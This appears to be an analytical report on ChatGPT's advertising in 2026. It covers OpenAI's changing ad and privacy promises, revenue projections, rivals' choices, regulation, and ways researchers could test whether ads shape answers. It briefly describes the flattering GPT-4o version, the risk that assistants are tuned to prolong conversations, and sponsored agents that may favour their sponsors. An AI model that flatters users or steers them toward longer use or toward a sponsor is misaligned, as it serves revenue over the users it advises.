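An annualized figure scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year. The last two figures come from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), which cautions that the jump may reflect a holiday peak. The August figure comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which also reports more than a billion weekly users.

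OpenAI said in October that ads had reached 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* instead gives 83 countries, and puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

How often users see an ad depends on what they ask. SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States in July and got ads on 25.94 percent of them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) notes that SE Ranking did not publish its list of prompts. The rate for ordinary conversations is probably much lower, since people don't ask about products in every conversation.

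### Which promises changed

| Promise in January or February 2026 | Later position |
|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | Unchanged |
| Advertisers cannot see conversations or buy users' data | Unchanged, but advertisers can send OpenAI data about purchases |
| During the test, no ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health | Since April, OpenAI no longer blocks all medical, legal and financial advice |
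| The test covers logged-in adults | Since April, people who have not logged in also see ads |
| Users can always avoid ads | Plus and Pro remain free of ads |

The ban on ads near health topics changed the most. The public revision record in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) shows that in April the company stopped blocking ads by default beside medical, legal and financial advice. By November the rule depended largely on the user's situation. An ad could appear beside a general question about dental insurance, but not beside a conversation about the user's own serious illness. The policy also bars ads beside conversations about grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The user who wants to send an angry message to a former partner should therefore see no ad beside the reply.

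OpenAI had introduced the original ban with the words "during our test", so it did not literally break a permanent promise. But Search Engine Journal found in August that the company had updated its February announcement three times without correcting the passage about the ban. Someone who read it that month would have believed health was still off limits.

The new rule may serve some users better. A person comparing dental plans might welcome an ad for a cheaper one, and a user's vulnerability is a better reason to withhold ads than a mention of dental care. But the rule is harder to apply. NYU Stern asks how a language model could recognize sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. Suppose people have 10 million sensitive conversations a week and OpenAI's filter misses 5 percent. Ads could then appear in half a million of them, and many of those users would have little idea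 that a rule existed to protect them.

SE Ranking found ads on 28.69 percent of the prompts it classed as healthcare. These prompts were commercial questions rather than accounts of someone's illness, so the finding does not show that the filter failed.

OpenAI's privacy policy shows a clearer reversal. In the version dated June 2025, OpenAI said that it did not share personal data for advertising that follows people across sites, or process it for targeted advertising. In the US version dated 30 April 2026, it says it may share limited data with marketing partners for targeted advertising unless the user opts out. OpenAI uses this data to promote its own products on sites such as Instagram. The Decoder reports that WIRED tested two free accounts and found the setting already switched on, while paying users had it off. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company does not share what people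 write in their chats. None of OpenAI's five advertising principles ruled out the change, but it contradicted what the company had told users about their data.

The same policy allows advertisers to tell OpenAI what a user has bought. OpenAI can then learn which ads lead to purchases. Purchases are a better measure of what an advertiser wants than clicks are, but they don't show whether buyers were glad of them later. OpenAI could learn more about that by also collecting data on returns, or by asking buyers a month later.

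OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which the company began testing in September. A user who clicks an ad can talk with an agent that a business sponsors. OpenAI had already mentioned in January that users might be able to ask questions about an ad. But its promise about independent answers covers ChatGPT's answers, and a business has an obvious reason to want the agent it sponsors to favour it. Users who move from ChatGPT to a sponsored agent may soon forget the difference.

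OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (October 2026) announced a visual ad format and more ways to measure ad results. By 10 November people were seeing ads while they waited for ChatGPT to make an image. One user got a pet-food ad although his conversation had nothing to do with dogs, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026). The same site's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* describes a standard ad that takes up more of the screen on desktop computers. SE Ranking judged about 14 percent of the ads in its July sample to be no closer to the user's prompt than to a random one, which falls short of the "truly relevant" ads OpenAI had said people would see.

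OpenAI has also arranged for two advertising exchanges, Magnite and PubMatic, to sell ChatGPT ad space it cannot fill itself. Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI still controls when and where each ad appears. OpenAI says it made the arrangement so that advertisers can buy ads with tools they already use. The exchanges let OpenAI earn money from conversations that previously earned none, so each additional message is now worth slightly more to the company.

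Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's January promise about time spent in the same way. The company did not repeat it in February, when it listed independent answers, private conversations and user control as things that "will always remain true", but it made a similar commitment in March in its account of the Model Spec. The January promise still stands, but none of these texts includes a figure that would show whether the company had kept it.

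### The skeptics' case

OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 and explained why in the New York Times two days after the first ads appeared. She compared OpenAI's path with Facebook's early decisions about advertising. According to PPC Land's summary, she argued that commercial pressure would push the company step by step toward closer ties with the advertising industry. The data-sharing in April and the exchanges in November fit her prediction.

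New ad formats, partners and ways to measure sales are weaker evidence for the claim that matters most to users, that revenue will eventually shape ChatGPT's answers, because almost any growing ad business adds them. Hitzig could be right about each of these steps even if ChatGPT's advice stayed as good as before. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user and keeps ads separate.

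Skeptics also point to an internal OpenAI memo from December 2025 that declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. According to press reports, it called for more use of user signals. OpenAI had relied on such signals before the GPT-4o rollback, but user signals also include users' reports that ChatGPT's code crashed, which are closer to considered judgments.

The memo also complicates the skeptics' account, because it paused OpenAI's work on advertising so that staff could improve the basic product. The pause probably cost the company little, since it announced its ad plans only about six weeks later. But for at least a short time, it put keeping users ahead of earning ad revenue from them. It may have done so out of concern for users or fear of losing them to a competitor.

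In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar wrote that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", people use them more deeply and persistently, and that this predictable use strengthens OpenAI's economics. Her post appeared two days after the company promised not to optimize for time spent. The two statements are compatible, since people form habits around useful tools, but they give OpenAI's researchers and finance staff different reasons to welcome rising usage.

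OpenAI expects advertising to become a much larger part of its business. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that in April the company told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade. Ads made up about 2.5 percent of its revenue in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. Bloomberg's sources say OpenAI forecasts total revenue of $280 billion in 2030, so if both forecasts came true, ads would provide more than a third of it.

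A rough calculation shows what this would take. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. At $3 billion a year, ads bring in $2.50 per weekly user:

Ad revenue per user = messages per user × ads per message × revenue per ad

To reach $100 billion with the same number of users, OpenAI would need about $83 per user, or 33 times as much. Even with twice as many users, it would need about 17 times as much per user. The company can raise revenue per ad by matching ads better or by attracting more competition among advertisers. It can also show ads in more replies or get people to send more messages, but its January promise rules out pursuing more messages. The forecast shows how much harder that promise may become to keep, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI will break it.

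So far, few users seem ready to leave over ads. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), the research firm Forrester reports that 83 percent of the 409 people it polled said they would keep using free assistants that carried ads, while only 6 percent said they would switch to a paid plan. Forrester did not weight the sample to match national populations, and the poll closed on the day the ad test began, so it measured what people expected to do.

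OpenAI's own evidence is also reassuring but limited. On 26 March, the company reported no effect on measures of consumer trust, which it did not publish, and said that few people dismissed ads. But people can ignore an ad without dismissing it, and six weeks is a short time for trust to change. Some of Google's tests of how people learn to ignore poor ads ran for months.

### Growth without ads

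One reply to the skeptics is that a company can grow very quickly without selling ads. Anthropic, which refuses ads partly because they would reward longer and more frequent use, reported annualized revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $47 billion in May 2026. For the quarter ending in June, Asianet Newsable reports revenue of $11.6 billion at Anthropic and $6.7 billion at OpenAI. The outlet is not a strong source for company accounts, but four such quarters would bring Anthropic about $46 billion, close to the May figure.

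OpenAI's history supports the same point. According to Friar's figures, its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, before ChatGPT carried any ads.

These figures show that an AI company can earn a great deal of money without ads. They are weaker evidence about whether candour is profitable. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and developers, who can often check the work. On such tasks, momentary satisfaction and reflective endorsement mostly favour the same responses, so a company can earn billions from them without having to choose between the two.

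Revenue from business customers may help people who ask an AI for personal advice. A company that earns most of its money from coding products loses little when a user who wanted flattery goes elsewhere. But it also has little financial reason to find out whether its advice about a marriage turned out well. The company's good intentions then matter more, because neither flattering these users nor neglecting them would cost it much revenue.

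In March, *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, in The Daily Upside, reported Friar's estimate that OpenAI gets about 60 percent of its revenue from consumers and 40 percent from business customers. It also gave annualized revenue of $25 billion for February. Together these figures imply about $15 billion a year from consumers. Ads brought in very little at the time, so subscriptions must have supplied nearly all of it. A comparable figure for Anthropic would show how much its success depends on people who bring it personal problems rather than companies that use it to write software.

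The size of subscription revenue matters because the skeptics' argument does not depend on ads. OpenAI was earning money mainly from people and businesses that paid for access when it released its most flattering version of GPT-4o, more than nine months before it showed its first ad. Refusing ads therefore does not by itself protect users from flattery.

Forrester expects Anthropic to introduce ads eventually, as the cost of serving free users rises. It bases this prediction on other companies' behaviour, including Altman's change of mind, but Anthropic's large business income gives it less need to follow them. Anthropic's refusal to run ads will be more informative if that income stops growing.

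### What companies gave up

Outsiders can learn more about a company's priorities from a decision that requires the company to give something up and has no other obvious benefit. By that standard, most of the known decisions in users' favour are moderate evidence of developers' priorities.

| Decision | What the company gave up | Another reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update | A version that reportedly raised daily returns | Public complaints |
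| OpenAI suggested breaks in long sessions | Some time and messages | Lower computing costs |
| OpenAI keeps ads out of vulnerable conversations | Revenue from those ads | Many advertisers avoid such topics |
| OpenAI lets free users refuse ads | Revenue from those users | They get fewer messages, which cost less to serve |
| Anthropic refuses ads | Revenue from free users | An advantage in marketing |

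The GPT-4o rollback probably reduced usage the most, but OpenAI made it in response to complaints. Complaints also led it to restore GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025. It acted within days both times, which suggests that public pressure can change a developer's conduct faster than any measure of long-term benefit can.

Anthropic's refusal to put ads in Claude has already helped its marketing. The company made it the theme of its Super Bowl campaign in February, and Forrester cites an analysis in which Anthropic's ads drew a more positive response than OpenAI's. The refusal can still be sincere, but Anthropic gave up less than the lost ad revenue would suggest, because some people may choose Claude for this reason.

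The limits for minors also cost OpenAI ad revenue from a group that advertisers usually value. The company shows no ads to account holders who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. This rule became harder to apply when OpenAI began showing ads to people who had not logged in, because it has much less evidence of their age.

Some cutbacks that look like restraint have a commercial explanation. In March 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, which by one estimate cost around $15 million a day to run. It also shelved a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT about six months after launching it, following slow adoption and problems with transactions. Neither decision shows much concern for what users would endorse on reflection.

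Other companies have made fewer public sacrifices. Microsoft has supported ads in its assistant, now called Copilot, since September 2023, and Google began testing them in AI Mode, a conversational form of search, in May 2025. SE Ranking found ads for only 2.64 percent of commercial searches in AI Mode, about a tenth of the rate it later found in ChatGPT. But the two samples used different prompts, and Google can show ads in the rest of its search engine, so the low rate is weak evidence of restraint. Google also earns more than $80 billion from advertising every quarter, so it can afford to introduce ads in AI Mode slowly.

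Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. This made each conversation more valuable to its existing business, and Meta gave up nothing. xAI added an animated companion called Ani to its Grok assistant in July 2025. Some people may value such a character after long reflection, but its appeal depends heavily on attachment, which in Kirk's trial grew even as users enjoyed the chatbot less. By contrast, the AI search company Perplexity launched ads in November 2024, but Forrester reported in February 2026 that its ad business appeared to be "on ice".

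### How law changes the payoff

A company may put users' considered interests first, even if it loses money by doing so, when the law makes the alternative more expensive. In August 2026 the European Union designated ChatGPT as a very large service under its Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot with this status. Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that OpenAI then had four months to comply with additional duties. It must identify and reduce risks, including harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing.

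The Act does not forbid companies to optimize for engagement, but it requires an independent audit each year and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so its largest possible fine would be about $2.1 billion. If a feature that encourages compulsive use earned the company an extra $200 million, the chance of the maximum fine would have to exceed about 9.5 percent for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so in practice the chance of being fined would have to be higher.

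European privacy law already affects the ads that users see. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, explains that OpenAI's European policy requires consent for personalized ads, which can draw on earlier chats. Without consent, OpenAI can still show generic ads based on the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, likewise reports that ads are based on the current topic until a user opts in. In the United States, OpenAI can use past chats for ads unless users turn the setting off. As Meta found with hidden like counts, most people keep the default setting, so requiring consent can change how much a company earns from them.

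Laws aimed at chatbots address engagement more directly, but mostly through reminders. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. In a December 2025 draft, China's internet regulator proposed banning providers from making dependence a design goal and requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The European Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design, but the act does not yet bind any company.

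Reminders cost a company little, and a user can dismiss one in a second. Lawsuits may change companies' incentives more. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that the company designed ChatGPT in ways that fostered psychological dependence. The court has to decide what caused his death, which is much harder than establishing whether a company showed a reminder. But such a case can force a company to disclose internal messages and test results. If these showed that staff had known about a harm and released the product anyway because of its usage figures, the company could lose far more than it gained from the release. The verdict against Meta and Google in K.G.M. v. Meta makes this risk more credible, although that case concerned social media.

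### How to tell "will not" from "has not yet"

A company that releases a flattering assistant may lack a good measure of what users endorse later, or it may have one and ignore it. Its ads, subscriptions and published principles look the same to outsiders either way, but its behavior once it has reliable long-term results would show which explanation is right.

OpenAI has promised since 2025 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and a follow-up panel large enough to compare two versions would cost it very little. The longer the company goes without publishing a result, the less convincing technical difficulty becomes as an explanation. Publishing results would not be enough on its own, however. It would be most informative if OpenAI cancelled a release because users in such a panel regretted the help, even though the version had raised subscriptions or return visits. If the company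 also published how much it had expected to gain, outsiders could see what it had given up.

Outside researchers can test OpenAI's claim that ads do not influence answers, and they do not need the company's cooperation. Because free users can refuse ads, researchers could send the same prompts from accounts with and without ads, then count the product recommendations and closing invitations to continue in the replies. If 40 percent of replies without ads and 43 percent of those with ads ended in such an invitation, researchers would need about 4,200 replies from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Any consistent difference would be serious evidence against the claim, provided the same model wrote both sets. Finding no difference would not settle the question, because OpenAI could have trained a single model toward longer conversations for all users.

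Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison as advertising grows and track responses to the same prompts across successive models. The skeptics' case will be much weaker if ads supply a third of OpenAI's revenue while its replies stay as brief and candid as before. If invitations to continue become more common with each release and the company still has no long-term results to justify them, "has not yet" will be hard to believe. Anthropic would face the corresponding test in a year when its sales to businesses fell and free users became a greater expense.
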